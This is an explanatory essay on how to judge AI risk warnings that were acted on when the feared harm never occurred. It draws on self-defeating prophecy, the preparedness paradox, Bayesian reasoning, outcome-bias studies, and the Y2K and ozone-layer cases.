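# Judging AI risk warnings that were acted on, when the feared harm did not occur

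## Why can a warning that was acted on look mistaken afterwards?

A heeded warning is one that led someone to take a precaution against the harm it described. Such warnings are hard to judge in hindsight because the harm doesn't occur if the precaution worked or if there was never any danger. Several disputes about artificial intelligence (AI) follow this pattern. A developer warns that people could misuse a new model, holds the model back or builds in protections, and then finds little of the misuse it feared. Critics call the warning overblown, and defenders reply that the precaution prevented the harm.

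The same problem arises in an invented case that doesn't involve AI. An engineer inspects a road bridge and tells the city it will fail within five years. The city closes the bridge for a summer and spends £2 million on steel reinforcement. Ten years later the bridge still stands. A councillor who voted against the work says the engineer frightened everyone for nothing. The engineer answers that the bridge stands because of the steel, and its survival is consistent with both accounts.

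### Self-defeating predictions

If the engineer was right about the bridge, the warning was a self-defeating prediction, meaning one that causes actions that stop it from coming true. The logician John Venn, in *Statistics as Applied to Human Action*, a chapter of his nineteenth-century book *The Logic of Chance*, illustrated the difficulty with the biblical story of Jonah. Jonah announces that the city of Nineveh will perish, the people repent, and God spares them. Venn argued that even perfect foresight would not have helped Jonah, because if he had announced that the people would repent and be spared, they might never have repented. A published forecast about people gives them a new motive, whereas an almanac's forecast does not affect the planets. Venn concluded that an unconditional prediction of this kind "is always in danger of causing its own falsification". A conditional prediction,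 such as "the city will perish unless its people repent", can cover both outcomes.

The sociologist Robert Merton named the opposite process in his 1948 paper *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. In his example, a rumour that a sound bank is insolvent leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. Only in a footnote did he mention the reverse case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so much that it does not come true. If the engineer's warning was of this kind, it was true of the bridge as it then stood and stopped being true because the city acted on it.

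Anyone who calls an unfulfilled forecast self-defeating assumes that the harm would have come without the precaution, which is the point in dispute. If a bridge was sound, a warning that it would collapse was wrong, even if people acted on it.

### The preparedness paradox

The preparedness paradox is the tendency to judge a danger small because preparation kept the damage small. It concerns what people later believe about the bridge, whereas the self-defeating prediction concerns what happened to it. General Omar Bradley used the phrase in a different sense before a congressional subcommittee in 1949, to describe a budget dilemma in which heavy military spending could bankrupt the country and light spending would leave the army unready. The phrase came back into circulation during the COVID-19 pandemic, when some people concluded that the restrictions had been unnecessary because the virus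 had not spread as predicted. Commentators also apply it to the year-2000 computer bug, which programmers spent years repairing in advance. The error can create new risks. After a levee has kept a river out for decades, people may come to think the land behind it is safe from floods and build houses there.

Michael Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, supplies a way to set the error out step by step. For Biggs, also a sociologist, a self-fulfilling prophecy needs two things. A belief must lead to behaviour that makes the belief true, and at least some of the people involved must misread the order of events, supposing that the belief merely reflected how things already were. Biggs leaves the suicidal prophecy aside for lack of space, but the scheme carries over to the bridge. On the engineer's account, events ran like this:

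1. The engineer believes that the bridge will fail.
2. The city therefore reinforces it.
3. Because of the reinforcement, the bridge stands.

The councillor adds a first step, that the bridge was sound all along, and says this is why it stands. People fall into the preparedness paradox when they believe the councillor's account but the engineer's is true.

Biggs grants that people can reasonably misread a self-fulfilling prophecy, since beliefs often do follow reality and many banks fail because they really are insolvent. The councillor's view is reasonable too, since engineers sometimes condemn sound bridges. The councillor may be right that this was a false alarm, meaning a warning of a danger that would not have occurred even without a precaution.

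The two accounts differ on what would have happened if the city had left the bridge alone. Some researchers can get close to observing a counterfactual like this. To measure the placebo effect, they give one group of patients an inert injection that the patients believe is a painkiller, leave a second group untreated, and compare the pain that the two groups report. The city can't make a similar comparison because it has no second, identical bridge to leave alone.

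### Rose's prevention paradox

Writers often call this problem the "prevention paradox", but the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose introduced that term in 1981 for a different idea. He was describing measures such as seat belts and immunisation, which bring large benefits to a population but offer very little to each person who takes part. The paradox arises because so many people are at low risk. In figures that Rose used, mothers under 30 had a risk of only 0.7 per 1,000 births of having a child with Down's syndrome, yet they accounted for 51% of cases because they had 78% of the births. Mothers aged 40 and over had more than 18 times the risk but accounted for 13% of cases. A programme aimed only at people at high risk can therefore miss most cases, while one aimed at everybody mostly reaches people who would have been fine without it.

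Rose's paradox can arise even when everyone accepts the danger. Everyone may agree that seat belts save lives and still wonder why one careful driver should bother. In the preparedness paradox, people doubt whether there was anything to prevent. People probably confuse the two because prevention has no visible beneficiaries in either case. Rose remarked that preventive medicine earns few grateful patients, since its successes are non-events. In a 2001 magazine article, *The paradox of prevention*, Simon Chapman complained similarly that patients send their doctors gifts and long letters, but nobody wakes up and thanks a road safety committee for keeping them alive the day before. *COVID-19*, a 2020 journal article on health policy, called the hidden, undervalued benefits of pandemic restrictions an example of Rose's paradox, but they don't fit Rose's own definition.

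### Alerts that deter an attack

Intelligence analysts face a harder version of the engineer's problem because the people they warn about, unlike cracks in a girder, can react to the warning. A terrorist who sees extra police at every station may call off the attack, and nobody may ever learn that it was planned. *Beyond the binary* (Ikani, 2025), an essay on evaluating intelligence warnings, quotes a 1994 remark that "most successful warnings appear to be false alarms" because they give officials time to avert or deter the threat.

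A commentary on War on the Rocks, a website about security policy, defends the precautions that officials took for a festive weekend on which no attack came. It complains that pundits fault governments both for an attack without a warning and for a warning without an attack. It adds that the money was well spent if vigilance prevented an attack or made one less likely. That is right, but the critics' point is that nobody has shown that vigilance had either effect.

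Ikani proposes grading warnings separately on whether the analysts understood the threat correctly and in time, whether the warning reached the right people, and whether those people took it seriously, rather than by how things turned out. A warning can then succeed even if the harm occurs. American agencies told the Biden administration that Russia could invade Ukraine in February 2022, and the administration believed them. Ikani counts this as a success even though the invasion went ahead. The scheme helps less with heeded warnings of harms that never came. Ikani's three detailed case studies are the COVID-19 pandemic in Britain, Russian interference in the 2016 American election and the annexation of Crimea. All of these happened, so an analyst can compare the warning with the event, which is impossible for an attack that the police may have deterred.

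### Four possible histories

Four cases are possible, depending on whether the danger was real and whether the city reinforced the bridge. The danger was real if the bridge would have collapsed without the reinforcement. The table assumes that reinforcement would prevent a collapse.

| | The city reinforces the bridge | The city does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **The danger was real** | No collapse (averted disaster) | Collapse (ignored true warning) |
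| **The danger was not real** | No collapse (heeded false alarm) | No collapse (ignored false alarm) |

The bridge collapses in one of the four histories, the ignored true warning, so knowing that it is still standing rules out only that one. Knowing that the city did the work also rules out the ignored false alarm. That leaves the averted disaster and the heeded false alarm, which are the two histories the engineer and the councillor are arguing about. More years of watching traffic cross the bridge will not show which of them happened.

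The public record of warnings is therefore skewed. People can clearly see that a warning was right only when it is ignored and the disaster happens. If they heed it and prevent the disaster, it looks the same as a false alarm. Counting every warning without a disaster as an error underrates the people who gave the warnings, but counting every one as a success is no better, because then none could ever be judged a false alarm.

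Real cases are less clear-cut than the table. A precaution may work only in part, reducing the damage from a real danger without preventing all of it. If the precaution was too weak or too late to stop a real danger, the absence of harm does count against the warning, and Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives the exact amount. The outcome is also seldom the only evidence. The city could ask a laboratory to test the old girders, and badly cracked steel would support the engineer's warning no matter how long the bridge had stood.

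### What a warning contains

Testing the girders helps because the engineer made more than one statement. A full report on the bridge might read: "The main girders have lost a third of their strength. There is a one in ten chance that the bridge will collapse within five years if nobody repairs it. The city should reinforce it now." Each of these statements needs its own evidence, though people tend to call the whole report a warning and ask whether it was right.

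The sentence about the girders describes the present state of the bridge. In disputes about AI, a **capability claim** similarly describes what a model can do now, such as guide someone without training through the steps of growing a dangerous virus. Experimenters can test this by giving people the task with and without the model. The claim can be true even if no disaster follows.

The one in ten is a **harm forecast**, a statement that a given harm will occur, with some probability, by some date. A true capability claim is not enough to support it. A model may be able to help make a virus while nobody who wants one has the patience, the equipment or the access to the model. Evidence for a forecast comes from what happens in the world, how often similar dangers have led to harm, and the forecaster's record over many cases. One bridge staying up hardly tests a one-in-ten forecast of collapse,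 because the bridge would most likely stay up even if the forecast were right. Once somebody repairs the bridge, the condition "if nobody repairs it" no longer holds, and the outcome tests the forecast even less directly.

"The city should reinforce it now" is a **precautionary recommendation**, advice to act against a possible harm. Such advice can be sound even when the harm is unlikely, if the harm would be costly enough compared with preventing it. If a collapse would cost £100 million, counting deaths as the city normally does, and the £2 million repair removes the risk entirely, the repair is worth its price, on average, whenever the chance of collapse exceeds 2 in 100. If the chance is one in ten, the expected loss is £10 million, five times the cost of the repair. Yet if the city repaired ten such bridges, about nine of them would have stood without the repair. The warnings about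 those bridges would be false alarms in the strict sense, but the advice would still have been good in all ten cases, given what the engineer knew at the time.

This does not excuse careless forecasting. In the original story, the engineer told the city that the bridge was certain to fail. If the evidence supported only one chance in ten, the councillor is right that the forecast was exaggerated and the engineer is right that the city should have bought the steel, so they can stop arguing about whether "the warning" was correct. Similarly, in many quarrels over AI warnings, one side attacks a forecast of harm while the other defends a recommendation or points to a test of what the model could do.

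### The disputed AI precautions

Most of these disputes concern three AI precautions. Staged release means publishing a model in steps, by size or by group of users, with time between steps to look for misuse, as OpenAI did in 2019 with its text generator GPT-2. Biosecurity safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping people make biological weapons, such as training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and answers, or restricting who may use it. Pre-deployment testing means checking a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release. It also provides evidence about capability claims.

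## What does the absence of harm prove?

When a feared harm does not occur, people should become somewhat less confident that the danger was real. How much less depends mainly on how well the precaution worked, which critics and defenders usually disagree about.

### A quiet year under Bayes' rule

Under Bayes' rule, an observation shifts belief towards whichever explanation made that observation more likely. Suppose a developer warns that fraudsters will use its new model to rob bank customers on a large scale. Before the release, an observer thinks there is a 40% chance that this danger is real. A real danger may take time to appear, so the observer gives it a 50% chance of producing a large fraud within a year if the developer does nothing. If the danger isn't real, no such fraud happens.

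Suppose there are 100 equally likely histories, 40 with a real danger and 60 without. If the developer does nothing, a large fraud occurs in 20 of the 40 dangerous histories, and luck prevents one in the other 20. An observer who sees no large fraud that year is in one of those 20 histories or one of the 60 without the danger. The danger is real in 20 of these 80, so belief in it falls from 40% to 25%.

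Now suppose the developer restricts access to the model, which cuts the chance that a real danger leads to a fraud from 50% to 10%. A fraud now occurs in only 4 of the 40 dangerous histories. The other 36 are quiet, as are the 60 histories without a danger, so after a quiet year the observer's belief in the danger is 36 out of 96, or 37.5%. The quiet year lowers that belief by only 2.5 percentage points, compared with 15 without the precaution.

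In general, if *p* is the belief beforehand and *h* is the chance that a real danger shows itself during the period, the belief after a quiet period is

*p*(1 − *h*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)]

A quiet period can lower belief in a danger or leave it unchanged, but it can't raise it, because a quiet period is certain if the danger isn't real and can't be more likely than that if it is. The evidence from further quiet years adds up. If a real danger has a fresh 10% chance of showing itself each year despite the precaution, and would have had a 50% chance without it, then about seven quiet years with the precaution lower belief as much as one quiet year without it.

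Doctors face a similar problem when a complication has never happened to their patients. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind surgeons that if none of *n* patients has had the complication, and *n* is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is 3/*n*. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without the complication therefore can't rule out a risk of 3%. This limit applies to operations done with precautions such as sterile instruments and monitoring. It doesn't measure the risk without them, just as a year without harm under restricted access doesn't directly measure what unrestricted access would have led to.

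The starting belief matters too. A statistics article, *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommends basing that belief on all the available information when the event has never occurred, partly because different supposedly neutral starting points can lead to conflicting advice. In the fraud example, a sceptic who began at 5% would end the quiet year at about 4.5% and the worried observer would end it at 37.5%, so the year would hardly bring them closer together.

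### How well did the precaution work?

The table keeps the 40% starting belief and the 50% chance of fraud without a precaution, and changes only the strength of the precaution.

| Chance that a real danger shows itself despite the precaution | Belief in the danger after a quiet year |
|---|---|
| 50% (the precaution is useless) | 25% |
| 30% | 32% |
| 10% | 37.5% |
| 0% (the precaution is perfect) | 40% |

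Two people can agree about everything else and still reach opposite ends of this table. A critic who thinks fraudsters could have used another company's model should lower their estimate to 25%, while a defender who thinks the restriction shut fraudsters out completely should keep theirs at 40%. Both are reasoning correctly from different beliefs about how well the restriction worked. To settle that, they need separate evidence, such as a comparison with places that took no precaution.

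The quiet year provides very little of that evidence. Suppose the observer thinks the restriction is equally likely to work as described or to do nothing. The chance of a quiet year is 96% if the restriction works and 80% if it does nothing, so seeing one raises the observer's confidence that it works only from 50% to about 55%.

A heeded false alarm is also followed by quiet, so defenders cannot show that a precaution succeeded by pointing to the quiet, as they often do. Even if the restriction works as well as the developer claims, 60 of the 96 quiet histories contained no danger, and another 20 would have been quiet without the restriction. It prevented a fraud in only 16 of them, or one in six. The restriction therefore probably did not prevent a fraud that year, though it may well have been worth having.

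Those 20 lucky histories can mislead critics, because a developer that took no precaution and had no trouble may conclude that it was safe. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* that organisations find it harder to learn from failures averted partly by chance than from obvious failures.

### Warnings of unlikely harms

Under the fraud warning, even a real danger could stay hidden for a time. Many warnings are weaker still, and give the harm only a small chance of happening. Like the one-in-ten forecast for the bridge, they will usually be followed by no harm even if they are exactly right. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a boy warns of a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers run out, find no wolf, and decide that his probabilities are wrong and that he is an alarmist. If the chance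 really was 5% each time, he would need to give fourteen independent warnings before a wolf was more likely than not to have appeared at least once.

If a forecaster issues ten independent warnings, each correctly putting the chance of harm at 10%, there is about a 35% chance that none of the harms occurs (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). An accurate forecaster can therefore look bad after ten warnings without harm.

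Evidence against the forecaster builds up slowly. Someone who began by finding the forecaster and a rival who put every one of the harms at 1% equally credible should be only 52% confident in the rival after one feared harm fails to occur, 72% after ten, and about 95% after thirty. Thirty is also the number at which the surgeons' rule gives an upper limit of 10%.

Warnings of this kind therefore need to be scored in groups. For example, a scorer can check whether roughly one in ten of the harms that a forecaster put at about 10% occurred. The Brier score, a standard measure, handles a mixture of probabilities by averaging the squared gap between each forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the harm occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If ten harms follow from 100 warnings, a forecaster who said 10% every time scores 0.09, one who said 0% scores 0.10, and one who said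 50% scores 0.25. The forecaster who dismissed every warning does almost as well as the accurate one, so the score needs to be read alongside the severity of the harms that the dismissive forecaster missed.

An assessment of past warnings has to include all of them, because critics and defenders each remember the ones that support their view. It also has to separate heeded warnings from ignored ones. If a forecaster gives each of several harms a 10% chance of occurring unless somebody acts, and people act effectively, fewer than one in ten of those harms will occur even if every forecast was right. Mixing the two kinds of warning therefore makes an accurate forecaster look like an alarmist. Forecasters can avoid some of this confusion by stating what they assume about precautions.

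Warnings that share an assumption should count for less in judging a forecaster's record than the same number of independent warnings. Suppose ten warnings about ten successive AI models all assume that amateurs can carry out difficult laboratory work if a model gives them good instructions. Say there is a 20% chance that the assumption is true, in which case each model has a 50% chance of leading to harm, and that otherwise none does. Each model then has a 10% chance of leading to harm, but the chance that none of the ten does is about 80%, compared with 35% if the risks were independent. If no harm occurred, the ten warnings would be closer to one mistake than to ten, if they were mistaken at all. Similarly, ten successful forecasts that all followed from one correct assumption deserve less credit than ten independent successes.

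Many AI warnings are probably correlated, since they concern similar models and similar misuse, and often come from the same few forecasters. A long list of warnings where the feared harm did not occur may therefore provide much less evidence than the same number of independent warnings would.

### Three meanings of "overblown"

People who call a warning overblown may mean that it overstated the probability of the harm, for example by putting it at 50% when the evidence supported 5%. They may mean that it overstated the severity, for example by predicting a national banking crisis when the likely result was a few thousand stolen deposits. Or they may mean that the precautions taken in response were more burdensome than the risk justified.

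A warning can be overblown in one of these ways but not the others. The bridge engineer exaggerated the probability, but the repair was still worth the money. A developer may state the risk accurately but withhold a useful model from millions of people for no good reason.

The absence of harm is mainly evidence about how likely the harm was, and it is weak evidence if someone took a precaution. It is almost no guide to how severe the harm would have been, because nobody can measure the damage from a fraud that didn't happen. A warning of thousands of thefts and a warning of a banking crisis look equally wrong after a year in which neither happens. Judging whether the response was out of proportion requires a separate calculation of its cost.

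### Was the precaution worth its cost?

The bridge repair passed the usual test, which compares a precaution's cost with the expected loss it avoids. That repair removed the risk entirely, but many precautions only reduce it, so in general a precaution is worth taking if

cost < (probability of harm without it − probability of harm with it) × loss

In the fraud example, the restriction cuts the chance of a large fraud within the year by 16 percentage points, from 20% (half of 40%) to 4%. If a fraud would cost £50 million, the restriction is worth up to £8 million. If it costs the developer and its customers £3 million in delay and lost business, it is well worth imposing, even though it would prevent no fraud in 84 cases out of 100.

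Weather forecasters have long used a version of this test. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* describes an experiment in which 354 psychology students played the role of a company that kept roads free of ice. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a day, and failing to salt them when it froze brought a $5,000 penalty. If salting always works, it saves money on average whenever the chance of frost is above 20%.

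At exactly 20%, salting and not salting cost the same on average, but a company that salts knows its bill in advance, while one that doesn't occasionally faces a large penalty. Stephenson (2025) derives formulas for both the average loss and its variance when people repeatedly predict severe events. Someone who could not survive one very bad outcome has reason to pay more for a precaution than the average alone would justify. An unneeded precaution can also do harm that the simple test omits. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, modified the weather forecasters' version to allow for users who stop complying after too many warnings without bad weather. By that reasoning, part of the harm from a false alarm is that people lose protection when they ignore a later warning.

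The test is weakest when people dispute the probabilities. The sceptic who gives the fraud danger only a 5% chance of being real will calculate a reduction of 2 percentage points, which makes the restriction worth £1 million, less than its £3 million cost. The test can't settle who is right, but with these figures it narrows the dispute to whether the danger's chance of being real is above or below 15%, the point at which the restriction breaks even. That threshold depends on how well the restriction works, which the two sides may also dispute. If the restriction were half as effective, it would break even at 30%.

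Some AI risks are hard to judge because the harm itself is unfamiliar, not just because the numbers are disputed. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) compares the most advanced AI systems with new medicines. Regulators who worry that a drug will damage the liver already know what liver damage is and roughly how serious it is, so they mostly need to find out how often the drug causes it. Analysts of advanced AI can't list every possible harm, because nobody has imagined some of them yet, and they have no record of losses from which to estimate the damage. Analysts who rely only on past experience will tend to leave such harms out, while anyone free to assume an enormous loss can make almost any precaution seem justified.

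Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and insurance underwriters separately estimate their probability and cost. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, the government asked them to estimate their losses if a car bomb scattered radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues' proposal would make the assumptions behind an AI warning easier to inspect, and might restrain both complacency and overreaction. It can't make the underwriters' estimates reliable where there are no past cases to check them against, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that deep uncertainty would remain.

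### Outcome bias

The expected-loss test uses only what the decision-maker could have known beforehand. People often judge decisions differently once they know how things turned out, even when they have all the relevant facts. Psychologists call this outcome bias.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania descriptions of 15 medical decisions. In one, a doctor chose to operate on the heart of a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. Students rated the quality of the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the doctor had made the same decision on the same odds. Across all the matched cases,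 students rated decisions 0.70 higher when they succeeded. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said no had also shown the bias in their ratings.

Twenty students is a small sample, and each of them saw both outcomes. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case online, under a plan registered in advance, with 692 people who each saw only one outcome. They rated the doctor's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision, the gap was 0.77. Only 44 participants said that the outcome should not count, and their ratings still differed by outcome. The replication used a single scenario and had no group that judged the decision without learning the outcome, so it can't show how much of the gap comes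 from praising success and how much from punishing failure.

Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments more closely resembles a heeded warning. Forty people judged choices between gambles with known odds, on a scale from −30 to 30. In one case, a man took a certain $200 instead of an 80% chance of $300. People rated his choice 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have lost, but only 9.3 if it would have won. Taking the certain money is like paying for a precaution. In real disputes about precautions, though, nobody sees what would have happened without them, so people may assume an outcome that fits what they already believe.

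Professionals show outcome bias as well. Roberts and Wernstedt (2019) surveyed American county emergency officials. They told one group of 45 that three counties had activated an emergency plan after a flood forecast, and that the flood came but did little damage. A second group of 45 read the same story, but with severe damage. In the first group, 98% rated the decision process better than average, compared with 80% in the second. In the first group, 91% thought the decision would improve the reputations of the officials who made it, compared with 58% in the second.

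The evidence is mixed on whether outcome bias makes people too harsh on precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. In the same survey, 27% of officials who imagined ignoring a flood forecast that came true said they would be extremely concerned about their jobs, compared with 3% of those who imagined preparing for a flood that never came. *Better safe than sorry* (DeKay, Patiño-Echeverri and Fischbeck, 2009) found that many people rated an unnecessary evacuation below a dam as a better outcome than no evacuation and no dam failure. That is odd, since the dam holds in both cases and the evacuation only adds cost and trouble.

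Blame for disasters can push officials to overreact. McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011), in *A policy maker's dilemma*, asked 111 Princeton students how much they would blame the government for failing to prevent various terrorist attacks. The students blamed it more for an attack with a hijacked aircraft than for one with a truck bomb, even though they thought the truck bomb more likely. In other studies, McGraw and colleagues found that reminding people how unlikely an attack had been did not reduce the blame once they believed it had happened. An official who expects to be judged this way has a reason to spend too much on rare but frightening dangers. AI developers may feel the same pressure, though none of these experiments tested them.

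Outcomes can still be fair evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that an outsider who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably treat a bad result as a hint that the decision was bad. Hershey and Baron later criticised other researchers for calling judgment by outcomes a bias without ruling out this kind of inference. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism rested on a probabilistic version of the fallacy of reasoning backwards from an effect to one of its possible causes. But such reasoning is sound under Bayes' rule so long as bad decisions lead to bad outcomes more often than good decisions do. It is a mistake, however, to give the outcome the same weight after learning the odds the decision-maker faced.

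Outsiders have more excuse for judging an AI developer by whether the harm occurred if it keeps its evidence secret, particularly if it has something to gain from exaggerating the danger. If the developer published its test results and estimates when it took the precaution, outsiders can check whether that evidence justified the precaution, and a year without harm should do little to change their judgment.

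## How have such disputes been settled outside AI?

The city in the bridge example had no second, unrepaired bridge for comparison. Investigators of real precautions sometimes have an approximate comparison, either because some places ignored the warning or because scientists understand the danger well enough to simulate what would have happened without the precaution. Critics of the spending on the year-2000 (Y2K) computer bug rely mainly on comparisons with places that did little to prepare. Atmospheric scientists have used simulations to study the ozone layer, and that dispute is much closer to being settled than the one over Y2K.

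### The year-2000 bug

For decades programmers saved computer memory by storing years as two digits, so a program could mistake 2000 for 1900. Predictions of the result ranged from absurd phone bills to what believers called The End of the World As We Know It. *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999) reports the rough odds that Anderson, a computer security specialist, gave Cambridge University in July 1998. He put the chance of serious national disruption in Britain, such as a power cut of more than two days, at 5%, and the chance of lesser but significant disruption at 15%. He gave 60% to indirect trouble from business failures abroad and 20% to no measurable economic damage.

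The 20% outcome is roughly what happened. In *The Y2K scare*, a sceptical review, the Australian economist Quiggin (2005) found no report from Australia or New Zealand of anything more serious than a bus ticket machine stamping the wrong date. Australia had spent an estimated A$12 billion on preparations, a figure Quiggin suspects is too high, and the world had spent as much as US$500 billion.

The Y2K fault was real. In 1986 Anderson worked for a bank that was installing new accounting software, and his manager noticed that it stored years as two digits. The software would first fail in 1999, on 180-day deposits. The bank installed it anyway and later spent a great deal on repairs. The dispute is therefore about how much of the spending was necessary.

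Quiggin's main evidence is that people who did little fared about as well as people who did a lot. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Italy repaired only critical systems. In November a quasi-official British group advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Those countries had no serious failures, and neither did most of the small businesses and schools that had not prepared. Quiggin concludes that most of the spending achieved nothing, and that outside a few critical systems the right policy was to wait for a fault to appear and then repair it ("fix on failure").

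He also argues that the sceptics had good evidence before the date arrived. The consultants Gartner Group had estimated that 35% of failures would come during 1999, as accounting systems began to handle dates in 2000. Nobody reported a critical failure that year, so Quiggin says the best estimate for 2000 was zero. That is a little too confident. If failures are independent, the surgeons' rule of three means that a year with none is compatible with an expected number of up to three, and so, by Gartner's split, with up to five or six in 2000. The lack of failures in 1999 was still strong evidence against hundreds in 2000.

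### What the Y2K comparison can and can't show

The American government's Y2K council answered that small firms seldom report faults they can fix quickly. In surveys before the date change, over 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K glitches, and the public had noticed almost none of them. This is a good reply to the claim that the bug was imaginary, but as Quiggin points out, it's a poor defence of the spending on small firms, because it implies that waiting to fix faults until they appeared worked.

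A better reply is that the unprepared benefited from other people's work. A small firm in Milan might run the same commercial software as a bank in New York and receive the same corrected version from the supplier. Quiggin objects that shared fixes can't explain why so little went wrong if, as the official account held, every organisation needed to check its own devices one by one. He also asks why Australia didn't copy Italy and wait. Perhaps it could have, but somebody had to write the corrections, so not everyone could wait, and Italy's experience is very weak evidence on whether the suppliers' work was worth paying for.

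Italy also can't be used to show what happens when critical systems are left alone, because it did work on them. Pressure from English-speaking countries also sped up repairs elsewhere, though Quiggin considers that pressure modestly successful.

Programmers also point to the faults they found and repaired in testing. Quiggin (2005), in *Mini Y2K on the way*, a blog post, dismissed such reports as anecdotes. Anderson's survey of Cambridge University is harder to dismiss. The university had more than a hundred departments and institutes and about thirty colleges, which between them treated patients, ran particle accelerators and let rooms like hotels. Each department listed its systems and either tested them or asked the supplier about them. Most were fine. Many of the rest needed only someone to reset the date in January, or would print a wrong date that nobody would read. The serious cases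 fell into two groups:

- Some systems, including all the affected major equipment such as magnetic resonance scanners, would have failed without a software patch, which the suppliers delivered in time.
- Others were beyond patching and the university replaced them, among them radiation counters, door-entry systems and burglar alarms. Anderson found a workaround for every one of these. If an electronic door failed, for example, a locksmith could fit an ordinary lock in half an hour.

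Anderson concluded that the university would not have been much worse off if it had done nothing. He published this on 11 December 1999, three weeks before anyone knew the outcome, so hindsight can't have shaped it. But his conclusion covers only the university's own efforts, not the suppliers' patches, which the university would have received anyway.

The different kinds of spending therefore deserve different verdicts. The case against checking office equipment and writing to suppliers for reassurance is strong, since both the comparison and the survey support it. The suppliers' patches look necessary, at least for expensive equipment. We can learn little from either kind of evidence about the large central systems of banks and governments, where Anderson himself still thought trouble was possible. Quiggin's position is closer to this than either side's slogans suggest. In *Y2K*, an essay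 written 25 years after the event, he accepts that mission-critical systems needed attention. In the comments, a software engineer recalls finding faults that would have affected a laboratory company serving millions of patients in Queensland, and Quiggin replies that for programmers in such organisations the repairs were a success.

Nobody has put a figure on each part. Australia's official 17-page account of its programme did not compare costs and benefits. Quiggin thinks the same incentives explain both the overspending and the lack of interest in studying it. Managers risked blame, and in America a lawsuit, if they skipped the work and something broke. They risked almost nothing by overspending, because they could always say that the lack of trouble proved the work had succeeded.

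### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In the mid-1980s scientists discovered that the ozone over Antarctica was severely depleted each spring, a loss that became known as the "ozone hole". In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFC production, and they later tightened it. The ozone layer did not collapse, and someone who has heard nothing about it for years might wonder whether it would have collapsed without the treaty.

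Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, estimated what the treaty had prevented by running a computer model of the atmosphere's chemistry twice, for the years up to 2013. Both runs used the weather that had occurred. The first also used the measured concentrations of ozone-destroying gases, and its ozone levels closely matched satellite readings. In the second, production of the gases kept growing by 3% a year after 1987. Because only the gases differed, the gap between the two runs gives the estimate.

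McKenzie, Bernhard and colleagues (2019), in *Success of Montreal Protocol Demonstrated by Comparing High-Quality UV Measurements*, did something similar for ultraviolet light, the original reason people worried about ozone. They compared readings from ground instruments at sites from Greenland to the South Pole with two independent models of a world without the treaty. The table gives the main near-term results. Ozone readings are in Dobson units, the standard measure of how much ozone lies overhead. Scientists count anything below 220 as a hole.

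| | Observed, with the treaty | Simulated, without it | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest ozone reading over the Arctic, spring 2011 | About 230 | Under 120 | Chipperfield and colleagues |
| Ozone loss over northern middle latitudes by about 2013 | About 4% | About 15% | Chipperfield and colleagues |
| Change in ultraviolet index at middle latitudes since the early 1990s | Roughly none | Up about 20% | McKenzie and colleagues |

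Without the Montreal Protocol, the Arctic would have had its own ozone hole by 2011, and the Antarctic hole would have been about 40% larger by 2013.

Longer simulations give much larger figures. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, found that continued growth of 3% a year would have destroyed 17% of the world's ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. McKenzie and colleagues estimated that ultraviolet levels at middle latitudes would have roughly quadrupled by 2100. The US Environmental Protection Agency expects the treaty to prevent 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100, according to a United Nations panel's 2020 update, *Environmental effects of stratospheric ozone depletion, UV radiation, and interactions with climate*.

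These distant figures deserve less confidence than the ones in the table. They assume growth of 3% a year, which is modest given that the gases were increasing by nearly 4% in the 1970s and 1980s. But as Chipperfield and colleagues point out, governments would probably have stepped in at some stage as the damage mounted. The figure for 2065 is therefore a sound estimate of what unrestricted CFCs would do to the atmosphere, but a much less reliable estimate of what would have happened if the 1987 negotiations had failed. The estimates for 2011 and 2013 are less affected by this problem because governments would have had less time to change course.

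Even so, the ozone counterfactual is far more secure than the Y2K one. Chemists had tested the mechanism in laboratories and in the atmosphere, and the model that predicts disaster without the treaty is the same one that reproduces what happened with it. Part of the harm had also already occurred, so nobody had to take the danger entirely on trust. (The mechanism did need revising along the way, since the Antarctic hole came as a surprise.)

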